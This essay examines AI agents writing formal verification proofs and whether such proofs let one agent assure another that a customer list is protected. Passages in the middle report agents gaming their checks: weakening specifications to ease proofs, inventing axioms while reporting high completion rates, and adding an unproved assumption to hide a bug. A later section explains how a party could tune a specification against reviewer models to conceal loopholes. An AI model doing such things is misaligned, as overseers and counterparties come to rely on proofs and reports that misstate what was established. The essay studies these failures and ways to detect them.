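The main theorem about CompCert, the verified C compiler, guarantees that properties proved about a C program also hold for the compiled program. Donaldson (2026) puts CompCert at 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 6,000 lines are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the languages involved mean, and 32,000 are proof. The ratio of proof to compiler is a little over 5 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4.

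CompCert's developers wrote much of the compiler in Rocq, the language of the proof, which made their work easier because a Rocq program is already a mathematical function. seL4 is written in C, and C code changes memory as it runs, so the seL4 team also had to prove that no operation damaged data that another one relied on.

A survey in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) found that the median large project between 2008 and 2022 verified 2,558 lines of code per person-year. seL4 was much slower, at about 790 lines per person-year, or about 435 including the work on its tools. Even at the median rate, verifying a harness of 500,000 lines would have taken nearly 200 person-years.

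### Proof size grows faster than program size

That estimate assumes that a program 100 times as long needs 100 times as much work. Evidence from seL4 suggests that it could need far more. Klein and colleagues describe a study that counted the distinct definitions in each theorem's statement and the total lines needed to prove it. In four parts of the seL4 proof and two other software proofs, the number of lines grew with the square of the number of definitions, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as many lines.

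The same researchers found that effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the length of the code grew in proportion to the length of its specification. If all three patterns hold together, doubling the size of a program quadruples the work. But the three studies measured different things, so this conclusion is only suggestive. The multiplier in the quadratic pattern also varied widely between projects, and the pattern was much weaker unless the researchers ignored definitions that a proof never used. In another study of about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, the pattern fit only about 50 well, most of them about software.

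Heiser and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems from small modules. For a specification with 100 definitions, the size of the proof is proportional to 100², or 10,000. For ten separate modules with 10 definitions each, the total is proportional to 10 × 10², or 1,000, a tenth as much. Engineers get this saving only if they can prove each module correct without looking inside the others. Donaldson cites members of the seL4 project who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof were rarely small or stable.

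If the quadratic pattern holds, verifying an enforcement program should take far less work than verifying a whole agent. A program a hundredth of the size could need a proof as little as a ten-thousandth as long.

### From single functions to a textbook

Donaldson moved from formal verification to randomized testing partly because proofs didn't scale to large systems. He regards the leading AI models of late 2025 as a sudden, large improvement in formal proof. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents from about that time on 849 proof tasks drawn from eight verified systems written in Rust. The best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of the tasks, in 7.2 minutes each on average, and also proved 33 functions that human experts hadn't finished. However, each task covered a single function, and experts had already written all the specifications.

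A few months later, Theorem Labs had agents translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq into Lean, and prove that each translation was equivalent to the original. The process had four steps:

1. A program generated the exact theorem that a correct translation had to satisfy.
2. An agent wrote the translation in Lean.
3. Another program converted the Lean version back into Rocq.
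4. The agent proved in Rocq that the original and the converted version were equivalent.

A program generated the theorems, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications. The agents completed 97% of the statements without help. Six very difficult statements held up the remaining 39. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates the final result at 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of proof, after removing duplicates.

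Splitting up the work was essential. Most statements depended on earlier ones, and agents that tried to handle more than nine of these dependencies at once never succeeded. Agents did much better when they could treat the earlier translations as already proved.

Theorem Labs estimates that the project would have taken people 2.75 person-years, and that AI made producing the proofs over 350 times faster. This comparison favors AI, since the 15 hours cover only the six difficult statements and leave out the work of building the tools. The project also used a textbook, which is much tidier than a working program.

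### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small operating system for teaching, modeled on Unix. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its kernel using Claude Code, a programming agent. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. That is less than seL4, but xv6 includes a file system, runs on several processor cores at once, and can be interrupted while the kernel itself is working. The verified version of seL4 used one core and avoided most such interruptions. Nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify, either.

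The proof covers the binary, which contains 8,725 machine instructions. It starts from a detailed model of a computer with eight cores, shared memory, a disk and a power supply that can fail at any moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the kernel's data stay consistent whatever order these parts act in. They also proved a theorem about what users see. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any output appears. They also didn't prove that one program can't leak data to another, a guarantee A would need for its customer list.

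So many things happen at once that a proof that considered the whole machine at every step would be unmanageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain pieces of memory and can ignore the rest. For example, a function that takes a lock gains ownership of the data the lock protects and gives it up when it releases the lock. Agents can therefore prove each function separately, assuming only the specifications of the functions it calls. A final set of files checks that the specifications fit together.

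The complete development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Tools generated 331,166 of them and agents wrote the rest. The project took 102 days, including the design of the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

According to the surviving records, which are missing about 9% of the sessions, the agents ran for 2,153 hours, with up to eight sessions at once. They produced 235 million tokens (words or word fragments) and took in 174 billion, nearly 99% of which was text the system had already processed and stored. The two researchers paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions and also rented several servers.

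The researchers also did a lot of work themselves, typing 6,058 prompts with about 160,000 words in all, roughly three times the length of their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and these were often just requests to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, the researchers made design decisions.

The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing useful abstractions. For the file system, they wrote specifications in terms of the contents of individual disk blocks. The specifications became so long that they couldn't finish the proofs until the researchers had the agents reason about files and directories instead. The agents also had trouble deciding which function should own which shared data.

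On several large tasks, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to stop it, discard its work and restart with a more precise request. Three of these tasks took three attempts. Another time, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug that it hadn't recognized.

Other agents could sometimes solve the problem. After one agent had spent about two days revising a flawed plan for part of the file system, the researchers asked two more agents to review it. The three exchanged drafts about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

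### SafeJIT

Web browsers run JavaScript with the help of just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions as it runs. A mistake in a JIT compiler can let a malicious website corrupt the browser's memory. Ebner built a small JavaScript engine with such a compiler, called SafeJIT, and had AI agents prove that it never crashes, whatever program it receives.

The proof is difficult because many of the instructions don't exist until someone runs a JavaScript program. The agents therefore wrote a model of the compiler in Lean and proved that it produces safe instructions for every valid input. They then proved that the compiler in the binary produces the same instructions as the model. B's harness may raise a similar problem, because many AI agents write programs and run them straight away.

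SafeJIT has 6,476 lines of C, and its two proofs, each for a different type of processor, have about 485,000 lines of Lean. An agent wrote the initial engine in less than two hours, but the finished engine and its proofs took four weeks. The agents read 8.4 billion tokens, 97% of them cached, and wrote 71 million.

Ebner was the only researcher and wrote just 182 prompts. In 68 of them he said something like "Excellent work, please continue!", but a few of the others mattered a lot. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, so they had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof to it. He also asked an agent based on another model to look for weaknesses in the claim, and it found two unrealistic assumptions about the computer.

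The difference between 182 prompts and 6,058 is a poor measure of how much more independent agents became in a few weeks. Ebner could reuse methods and some code from the xv6 project. SafeJIT also does only one thing at a time, and its developers had designed it for verification. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't necessarily show that its answers are right.

### Comparing the ratios

The table uses each project's main published figures. The seL4 row shows the original proof, before the team extended it to the binary.

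| Project | What the proof establishes | Level | Program (lines) | Proof (lines) | Ratio | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compilation preserves what a program does | Source code | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 | – |
| seL4 | The code follows a full specification | Source code | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years, or 11 without tools |
| lf-lean | Translations match the originals | Source code | 25,000 | 215,000 | 9 | 15 hours of human work, without tools |
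| xv6 | The kernel stays consistent, and some commands give only permitted output | Binary | 6,657 | 1,597,000 | 240 | 2 people and AI agents, 102 days |
| SafeJIT | The engine never crashes | Two binaries | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 | 1 person and AI agents, 4 weeks |

Much of the difference in the table between proofs by AI agents and proofs by people comes from what the projects counted, so the table doesn't show that an AI agent's proof has to be ten times as long. Without the generated files, xv6's ratio falls from 240 to 190. Counting only the lines specifically about the kernel, about 725,000, lowers it to 109. The rest include general theory about the processor, which other projects could reuse, and proofs about programs such as the command shell, whose code isn't part of the 6,657 lines.

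SafeJIT's ratio of 75 covers two proofs of largely the same program. Separately, the proofs have about 41 lines per line of C for one processor and 52 for the other. lf-lean's ratio is 9 when measured against the Lean translation and 36 when measured against the 6,000 lines of the original. seL4's ratio rose to about 60 after the team added proofs about the binary and the security properties.

Proofs about a program's binary are much longer than proofs about its source code, because one line of C can become several instructions and the proof has to account for what each one does to the processor. The advantage of proving the binary correct is that nobody has to trust the compiler.

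Agents also have less reason to keep proofs short. When people wrote every line, it was worth spending a week to find an argument that would save a month of typing. Human experts also rely on general commands that make the proof assistant search for the details. Kaashoek and Zeldovich often had their agents spell out those details instead, because the computer could then check the proof faster. Ebner likewise found that making proofs more mechanical helped more than making them shorter.

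Some of the xv6 proof's length was unnecessary. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later asked an agent to convert the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, the result was about half as long.

The total work fell despite the extra length because each line took so much less work to write. The seL4 project produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, while the agents working on xv6 wrote about 12,400 lines a day.

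The drop in the cost of a whole proof is harder to estimate. The xv6 subscriptions cost about 45 cents per line of code, compared with $350 for seL4, but the xv6 figure leaves out wages and servers. Heiser and colleagues' numbers imply about $250,000 per person-year. If both xv6 researchers had worked full time for all 102 days at that rate, their labor would have cost about $140,000, or $21 per line. On these assumptions, the cost per line fell by a factor of about 16, and most of the remaining cost is the labor of two experts.

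### Checking the proofs

If B supplies the proof, A doesn't have to do any of this work, but A still has to check the proof. The full xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and the Lean version takes about a fifth of that. In the SafeJIT project, preparing the processor model takes about 45 minutes of computing time. Some steps about arithmetic take five minutes each but can run in parallel.

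A proof's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. The 17-million-line Riemann proof is more than ten times as long as the xv6 proof, but one program checked it in just over three minutes. That program received a finished proof with every step written out, whereas the 81 minutes for xv6 include building the proof from its source files and confirming which unproved assumptions it uses. B could build the proof itself and send A only the finished steps.

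Reading the theorem may take A longer than checking its proof. A can leave the 1.6 million lines to the computer, but it has to know what the theorem means. For xv6's theorem about the command shell, that requires reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and the standard model of the processor.

### A harness of 500,000 lines

A 500,000-line harness, about half the size of Codex's, would need 120 million lines of proof at xv6's ratio of proof to code. That is about seven times as long as the Riemann proof and 75 times as long as the xv6 proof.

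If everything else grew in proportion, the subscriptions would cost about $225,000, and two researchers would need 21 years. Seventy-five pairs could do it in 102 days if they could divide the work perfectly. Checking the result would take about 100 hours on the machine used for xv6. Such a proof would make no sense for a single job, but a company whose agent had millions of customers could probably afford it.

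The estimate could easily be too low:

- If the proof grows with the square of the program, it would need about 9 billion lines, not 120 million.
- A harness depends on libraries and an operating system that aren't part of the 500,000 lines. To keep such code out of the SafeJIT proof, Ebner's agents wrote their own version of the standard C library.
- Kernels have fairly clear jobs, but nobody has written a full specification for a harness. Discovering a specification through failed proofs was one of the slowest parts of the xv6 project, and each change would affect far more files here.
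- The harness would probably change many times before anyone finished the proof.

It could also be far too high. A harness doesn't control page tables or respond to hardware interrupts, so a proof about its source code might be enough if A trusts the compiler. At seL4's original ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, that would take 11.5 million lines, fewer than the Riemann proof. Later projects can reuse general theory, and the Lean version of xv6 shows that agents' proofs can shrink considerably. Better models may also need less help with design, which took most of the researchers' attention.

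Leaving most of the harness unverified would save the most work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 and proved, without verifying the program inside it, that the program can't change files except through ones already open when it starts. Engineers used seL4 similarly on an unmanned Boeing helicopter to separate the critical software from ordinary Linux programs. According to Klein and colleagues, professional testers with full control of the Linux part couldn't break out of it or disrupt the rest of the system.

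An enforcement program could confine B's model and most of its harness in the same way. If that program had 5,000 lines, its proof would need only 1.2 million lines even at xv6's ratio of proof to code, which is fewer than agents have already written for xv6.

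## What a finished proof leaves out

A finished proof about an enforcement program would show A that the program meets its specification on a mathematical model of a computer. A cares about what happens to its customer list on a real one. A valid proof can fail to protect the list for three reasons:

- The proof relies on false assumptions about the machine or the software around the program.
- The theorem is true but guarantees less than its readers think.
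- The statement is empty, or so weak that a bad program satisfies it.

A proof checker doesn't detect any of these, because it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement. Donaldson therefore considers reviewing and testing specifications more important than ever, now that AI writes the proofs.

### False assumptions about the machine

SafeJIT's developers had already finished proving that the verified JavaScript engine never crashes. They then learned that the proof assumed an unrealistic computer. One version of SafeJIT runs on RISC-V, an open processor design. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. SafeJIT writes new instructions as it runs, and a RISC-V processor may keep using the old copies until the program has the operating system flush the cache.

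The first model had no instruction cache. The engine requested a flush but ignored the reply, so it would have run the new code even if the flush had failed. Ebner's agents then added a rule to the model that running a newly written byte counts as a crash until a flush succeeds. The proof stopped working, and the agents changed the engine to discard the new code if the flush fails.

The other fault involved memory addresses. SafeJIT stores each address in 48 bits. The model assumed that Linux places everything below 2^38, but on some RISC-V machines addresses can go up to 2^56. SafeJIT would have cut off the top bits of an address too large for 48 bits and accessed the wrong memory. Once the model allowed these larger addresses, the proof failed again, and the engine now refuses memory at or above 2^47. Neither fault had shown up in earlier tests, which included about 200 malformed programs.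 The agent that wrote the proofs had also written this part of the model, and made the same optimistic assumptions in both.

A mistake in a model is most dangerous when the modeled computer behaves better than a real one, because the proof can then succeed for a faulty program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake of the opposite kind in the official RISC-V model. A processor looks up memory in a table and marks the entries it has used. In the model, one core could write its mark without checking whether another core had just removed the entry, which restored memory access that the kernel had revoked. They noticed because they couldn't complete their proof, so the mistake delayed their work but didn't lead to a false guarantee.

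Other errors came from the tools that translate the official model for proof assistants. In the Lean translation that SafeJIT used, missing parentheses made every floating-point register only eight bits wide. An agent converting the xv6 proof to Lean found that the translated model always evaluated both halves of an "and", even when the first was false and the processor should have skipped the second.

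Kaashoek and Zeldovich also compared their model with other implementations of RISC-V. They ran 77 short tests on an emulator and, where possible, on a physical board and a simulated processor. They then tried to prove that the model allowed each result. This exposed 35 discrepancies. Many involved features that xv6 doesn't use, but some were more serious. For example, the modeled disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the disk model and updated the proofs that relied on it. They acknowledge that such tests don't cover every case.

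### Faults in the surrounding software

A verified program usually depends on software that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on the Lean version of zlib, the compression library mentioned earlier. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it look for bugs. In about 105 million automated test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

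A 156-byte zip file triggered the error. Its stated data size is almost 2^64 bytes. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, which takes the total past the largest number it can represent, so the total wraps around to about 23. The runtime then reads the data into a space of that size. The agent also made the program run out of memory by attacking the code that reads archive headers, which no theorem covered.

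Earlier studies found a similar pattern. The tests of CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified parts. Researchers later examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes their summary, which reports 16 bugs, many with serious consequences such as crashed servers or wrong results. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, adds that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the code connecting the verified parts to everything else. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

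Customers can find it hard to tell where the verified code ends. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026), published by Kobeissi's company, raises the count to sixteen, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms.

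Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, another library with formal proofs. To resolve such a dispute, a customer has to ask which files and properties the proofs cover, because the word "verified" on a product doesn't specify them.

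### Guarantees that leave something out

SafeJIT's theorem guarantees that the engine never crashes, but an engine that exited immediately without running anything would also satisfy the theorem. Ebner therefore cites benchmarks as evidence that the engine does useful work. In them, its compiled code ran 2 to 25 times faster than its interpreter.

One of the main theorems about the Lean version of zlib is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. This theorem alone doesn't cover a file from a stranger, which may not have come from the compressor. A compressor and decompressor that both left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

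For the file job, A would want several kinds of guarantee, and a program can satisfy any one of them and still be useless or harmful:

| Guarantee | Meaning | A program that satisfies it but fails A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No event on a list of forbidden events happens | Never starts the job |
| Correctness | Any result is the right one | Returns the right result and keeps a copy of the list |
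| Progress | The job eventually finishes | Finishes with the wrong result |
| Secrecy | Nothing an outsider can observe depends on the list | Deletes the list without reading it |

The theorems about xv6 and SafeJIT guarantee neither progress nor secrecy. Researchers know how to state both properties, but each needs its own theorem and proof.

### Statements that are empty or too weak

The xv6 project once had a theorem that files would survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the computer began with a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart. It was therefore useless, because it didn't cover a disk in the state a crash had left it in.

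An agent had recorded this problem in a design document, but the document was long and full of minor details, and the researchers hadn't read all of it. They learned of the problem near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all remaining work was finished and archive the documents, and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished.

Agents also weakened specifications early in the project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file. They often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined terms so that the result became less useful or even empty. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clear to the agents what they weren't supposed to change.

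The structure of a large proof provides some protection against this. Suppose function F calls function G, and an agent weakens G's specification. The proof about F relies on that specification, so it will probably fail. But nothing in the proof relies on the final theorem. If an agent weakens that theorem, every proof may still pass, and someone has to read the theorem to notice the change.

Agents can also assume what they are supposed to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for a widely used library. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the AI had invented and another 5 broke other parts of the project. At that stage, the rules against cheating were only in the AI's instructions. The developers replaced them with automatic checks that, for example, detect changes to files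 the AI must not edit.

Invented axioms are fairly easy to catch, because a proof assistant can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ebner checked this list at each milestone, and also checked whether the theorem had changed and whether any proof contained a placeholder. But the list wouldn't have exposed the problem with the crash theorem, because the unrealistic restart was part of the theorem's statement.

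A theorem whose assumptions can't all be true at once is even worse, because it would hold for every program, good or bad. To rule this out, someone has to show that at least one situation meets all the assumptions. SafeJIT's theorem applies to any state in which Linux has just started the engine. Ebner's agents proved that suitable contents exist for the processor's registers, but they didn't construct a complete starting state with the program loaded in memory. The definition of a starting state closely follows what Linux does, so it is probably satisfiable, but the proof doesn't establish that.

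### What a person still has to read

To know what xv6's theorem about the command shell means, a person has to read the definitions it uses:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| What the commands may print | 1,591 |
| Disk and other devices | 1,797 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
| Initial contents of the disk | 37 |
| **Total written for the project** | **4,627** |
| Official RISC-V model, translated into Rocq | 21,212 |

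Together with the RISC-V model, that makes about 26,000 lines, less than 2% of the length of the xv6 proof but nearly four times the length of the kernel. Someone checking a single small program could spend less time reading its code than reading the theorem about it.

Proving the theorem is more worthwhile when many people share the work. The RISC-V model has other users who may find its errors, and proofs about other programs on the same machine could reuse the device definitions. Only the 1,591 lines about printed output are specific to this theorem. A reader also has to trust several tools, including the proof checker and a script that copies the kernel's binary into Rocq.

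### When the other side writes the specification

The xv6 and SafeJIT teams wanted meaningful theorems and still came close to accepting empty or unrealistic ones. B's owner may actually want a loophole, because a statement that accidentally permits a copy of the list is worth 2 more to B than a sound one. If B writes both the statement and the proof, A has to find every loophole, because a single one is enough for B.

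The proof doesn't make A more confident that the statement is right. In the example where a leak gives A -100, A has to be more than 98% sure that the statement has no loophole B would use, even if A is certain that the proof is valid.

Having A write the specification creates the opposite problem. A could make the conditions for payment so strict that no honest program meets them, then collect a refund after B has done the work. A proof checker applies the conditions as written, whereas a court could consider what the two sides meant. A and B would be safer with a standard specification written by someone with no stake in the deal, ideally one that many other agents have already used.

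B could also exploit differences between a program and the translated version that someone verifies. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines a tool that translates Rust programs into another language for verification, and identifies several ways the translation can differ from the original, so that insecure code could pass as verified. A can avoid this risk by asking for a proof about the binary, as in the xv6 and SafeJIT projects, although such proofs are longer.

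### Specifying the file job

B promised to use the file for only one job and then delete it. To make this as easy as possible, suppose the job is to remove duplicate entries from the customer list.

"Delete" is harder to define than it looks. One definition might be "after the job, no file on B's machine contains the list". In xv6's specification, the description of the file system no longer includes a file once it has no name left. But on Unix-like systems, a program that opened the file earlier can keep reading it, so B could open the list, delete its name and carry on reading. The specification doesn't cover programs that do this, or describe what is left in free disk space.

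A second attempt is "after the job, the bytes of the list appear nowhere in B's memory or on its disk". B could satisfy this by adding 1 to every byte and keeping the result. A could forbid that trick, but B could encode the list in endless other ways.

Comparing two runs works better. If B has deleted the list, everything left on its machine should be the same as if A had sent a different list. This test rules out every encoding of the list, because an encoded copy would differ between the runs. But the test is too strict, since B couldn't even keep a count of the entries it processed for billing. A can allow the count by comparing only lists of the same length.

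"Only" is difficult because it refers to everything else B might do. The specification has to cover every way information could leave, but it can cover only those in its model of the machine. The sandbox in xv6, for example, blocks six kinds of request, including opening files, but the program inside can still use the console if it had access when it started, so it could print a fake command prompt. The theorem therefore allows any output from the moment someone runs a sandboxed program until the computer restarts, including A's customer list printed on the screen.

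With these problems in mind, A might propose the following:

> Take any two lists x and y of the same length. Run B's program once on each, with all other inputs and random numbers the same. Then (1) anything B sends to A in the first run is x without its duplicates, (2) everything B sends to anyone else is the same in both runs, and B sends it at the same time, and (3) from one hour after B receives the list, everything stored on B's machine is the same in both runs.

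The third condition would also stop B from remembering that A has four thousand customers in Spain, because another list of the same length might have none. The one-hour limit is needed because if the condition applied only "after the job is finished", B could keep the list forever by never finishing. "B's machine" also has to include the model provider's server if B uses one.

This version no longer limits what B uses the list for, so B may analyze it in any way during the hour. B might sort the customers by country as a step in finding duplicates or as market research, and the program's instructions would be identical. The specification describes what the program does, while "use for one job" also refers to why. This may not matter for removing duplicates, since B can't keep or send anything it learns.

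It matters more when a job has no single right answer. Suppose A asks B which customers to call first. The first condition couldn't be checked, because there would be no correct answer to compare B's with, and B could rank last the customers that B's owner hopes to win over.

If B's model reads the list, B couldn't prove the second and third conditions directly, because the proof would have to cover everything the model might do. The sandbox described earlier avoids this problem if it ends by restoring the machine to a copy made before the list arrived. An ordinary program can compare the result with the original list before releasing the result. A and B would then need proofs only about the sandbox and this program.

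### Review by another model

The best reply to these worries is that AI can also look for mistakes in specifications. Ebner asked an agent based on a different model to look for weaknesses in the claim about SafeJIT, and it found both the instruction cache fault and the address fault within minutes. Ebner recommends making such reviews routine.

This is good evidence that a review can take few resources and can catch mistakes that both a proof and ordinary testing missed. The proof then made the review more useful, because once the agents corrected the model, the failed proof steps showed which code needed to change.

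A review is much weaker evidence that a specification is sound, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed. In the xv6 project, a second reviewer found design problems that the first had missed, and new ones kept turning up in further rounds of review.

Two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all faults, and it found 8, then there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, which leaves about 6. But reviewers based on similar models may well miss the same faults, and then more than 6 would remain.

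Nobody had hidden SafeJIT's faults on purpose, either. B's owner could run the same reviewing models before making an offer, and keep revising the specification until none of them noticed the loophole. A could use a reviewer that B can't test against, or refuse any specification that B wrote for this deal. A standard specification would be harder for B to exploit, because B couldn't tailor it to the reviewers and other users would have their own reasons to look for loopholes.

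## Keeping a proof valid as the program changes

Suppose B's specification has no loopholes and B has proved that its program meets it. If B's owner then updates the program, the proof still holds for the old version, but nobody has proved that the new version meets the specification.

SafeJIT's theorem, for example, refers to the exact bytes of the executable file. Changing one byte produces a different program, which needs its own theorem and proof. How much of the old proof B can reuse depends on what changed. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) lists changes to the code, the proof and the proof assistant. Updates to the proof assistant can break proofs about unchanged code.

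De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected to formal verification in 1979 on the grounds that real programs change. In a passage Donaldson quotes, they wrote that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that was sure to stay the same, but they saw no reason why verifying a modified version should be any easier than verifying the original. Experience since then suggests that it is easier after most changes, though not all.

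### Upkeep before AI agents

The seL4 team recorded what changes cost while the kernel was still developing:

| Change | Programming | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimization | – | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call combining existing ones | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

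Adding reply capabilities, which are permissions that let one program answer another's request, to seL4 took little code. But re-verification required about 17% of the original proof effort because the change broke assumptions that the whole proof relied on. Much of the seL4 proof concerns invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. If a kernel has 100 operations, adding another requires only a proof that the new one preserves the existing invariants, but changing an invariant means revisiting the proofs for all 100.

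The seL4 proof has grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million, according to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*. Klein and Kolanski report that an automated system checks the proofs whenever the code or the proofs change, and records which version of the proof applies to which version of the code. A would need the same record for B.

Some features waited years for a proof. One of them, MCS, lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor without the critical ones missing their deadlines. An old version of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* postponed the MCS proof to the end of 2020, and in March 2026 Heiser still expected it in 2027. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced the finished proof for RISC-V processors in 2026, with a version for Arm still to come. Until the proof was finished, anyone who needed MCS had to use a kernel without this proof. In 2024, 18 of the kernel's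 32 configurations had proofs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*.

A guarantee can also go out of date even if the program doesn't change. The seL4 researchers had calculated the longest time any kernel operation could take. Heiser reports that this analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction, and the team had to redo it for RISC-V.

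Automated tools brought a different problem, in that code could stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. Amazon Web Services made heavy use of Dafny, a language whose verifier leaves most of the proof search to an automatic solver. Donaldson cites reports that such failures delayed releases of one product. The solver's search depends on the exact form of its input, so even renaming a variable can make it fail.

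### Repairing broken proofs

In 2020, Ringer and colleagues described early tools for repairing proofs, but a year later Klein and Kolanski still considered automatic repair to be at an early stage. Some broken proofs are easy to fix. If a programmer moves part of a function into a separate helper function, the program behaves as before, but the old proof may fail because it lacks an instruction to expand the helper's definition. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested a repair that adds the helper's name to the proof. The repair fixed 109 of the 139 failures to which it applied, typically by changing two tokens on one line.

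Other repairs require new reasoning. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system in which an agent fixes bugs in a verified compiler and updates the correctness proofs to match. An earlier tool, Sisyphus, needed a human developer to supply key missing parts.

Agents that can prove single theorems may not be able to keep a large proof valid as the program changes. Li (2025) points out in *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries* that existing benchmarks largely ignored the upkeep of large proofs, and introduces a benchmark based on real changes to a library. Researchers on the xv6 project provide a more detailed record of repairs to one large proof, which they measured over several months.

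### The cost of updating xv6

Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. Records survive for 25 of these updates, and the researchers also measured three updates to the official RISC-V model:

| Update | Agent time |
|---|---|
| Cheapest kernel update | 2 minutes |
| Median kernel update | 35 minutes |
| Most expensive kernel update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 measured kernel updates | 39.5 hours |
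| Three updates to the processor model | 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours |

The median kernel update took two prompts, and all 25 took 157. The updates account for 1.8% of the agents' total running time. They averaged about 95 minutes each, much more than the median time, because the longest update took nearly a third of the time spent on all 25.

Most of the changes were mechanical. If a function grows by eight bytes, the code after it may move by eight bytes, and instructions that refer to that code change too. Every proof that mentions an old address then fails, although the program's logic is the same. Over the 26 updates, about 1.5 million lines of generated files changed, compared with 118,420 lines of specifications and proofs that agents had written.

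Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would have been willing to repair all this after every recompilation. They had agents write scripts for the routine work and replace numerical addresses with names wherever possible. Ebner also used names in the SafeJIT proof, and he compiled each of SafeJIT's code generators separately with the C compiler, so that changing one didn't alter the machine code of the others or break the proofs about them.

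Updates took a long time when they changed what the program or the machine did. In the 12.2-hour update, the kernel gained a new check, so its specification had to change, and most of the addresses also moved. The 10.9-hour update corrected how the processor model marks entries in its memory tables, which meant revising the proofs about those tables. That update also included several unrelated changes to the model.

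The table omits one of the hardest repairs. Tests showed that the researchers' own model of shared memory was too simple, and replacing it led to the two-day file-system impasse described earlier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that agents wrote new specifications and proofs more readily than they revised old ones. Even simple reorganizations needed careful supervision, because agents tended to return to the original design.

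Most of the changes to xv6 were bug fixes, and none of the measured updates was clearly as disruptive as reply capabilities were for seL4, so the results don't show that agents have cut a person-year of work to 12 hours. SafeJIT is a closer comparison. In about eight days after completing the first version, Ebner's agents added objects, automatic memory management and several optimizations, and merged each feature only when the proof covered it. These additions were substantial, but SafeJIT's theorem guarantees much less than seL4's.

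A's work also depends on the kind of update. If only addresses have moved, the specification is unchanged, and A just has to run the checker on the new proof. If the specification has changed, A has to read the changes and look for loopholes again.

### How long a verified version lasts

The most frequently updated of the harnesses mentioned earlier averaged 18 releases a week, or one about every nine hours. If B's owner installed each release immediately, about one in nine jobs lasting an hour would have an update partway through. A promise lasting a year would have to remain valid through more than 900 releases.

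If B's harness had 500,000 lines, 75 times as many as xv6, and repair time grew in proportion, repairing the proof after a median update would take about 44 hours of agent time. Five agents that divided the work perfectly could finish in about nine hours, but by then the next release would be replacing the version they had worked on. B's owner could avoid this by holding back each release until its proof was ready, as Ebner did with new features, but releases would be slower.

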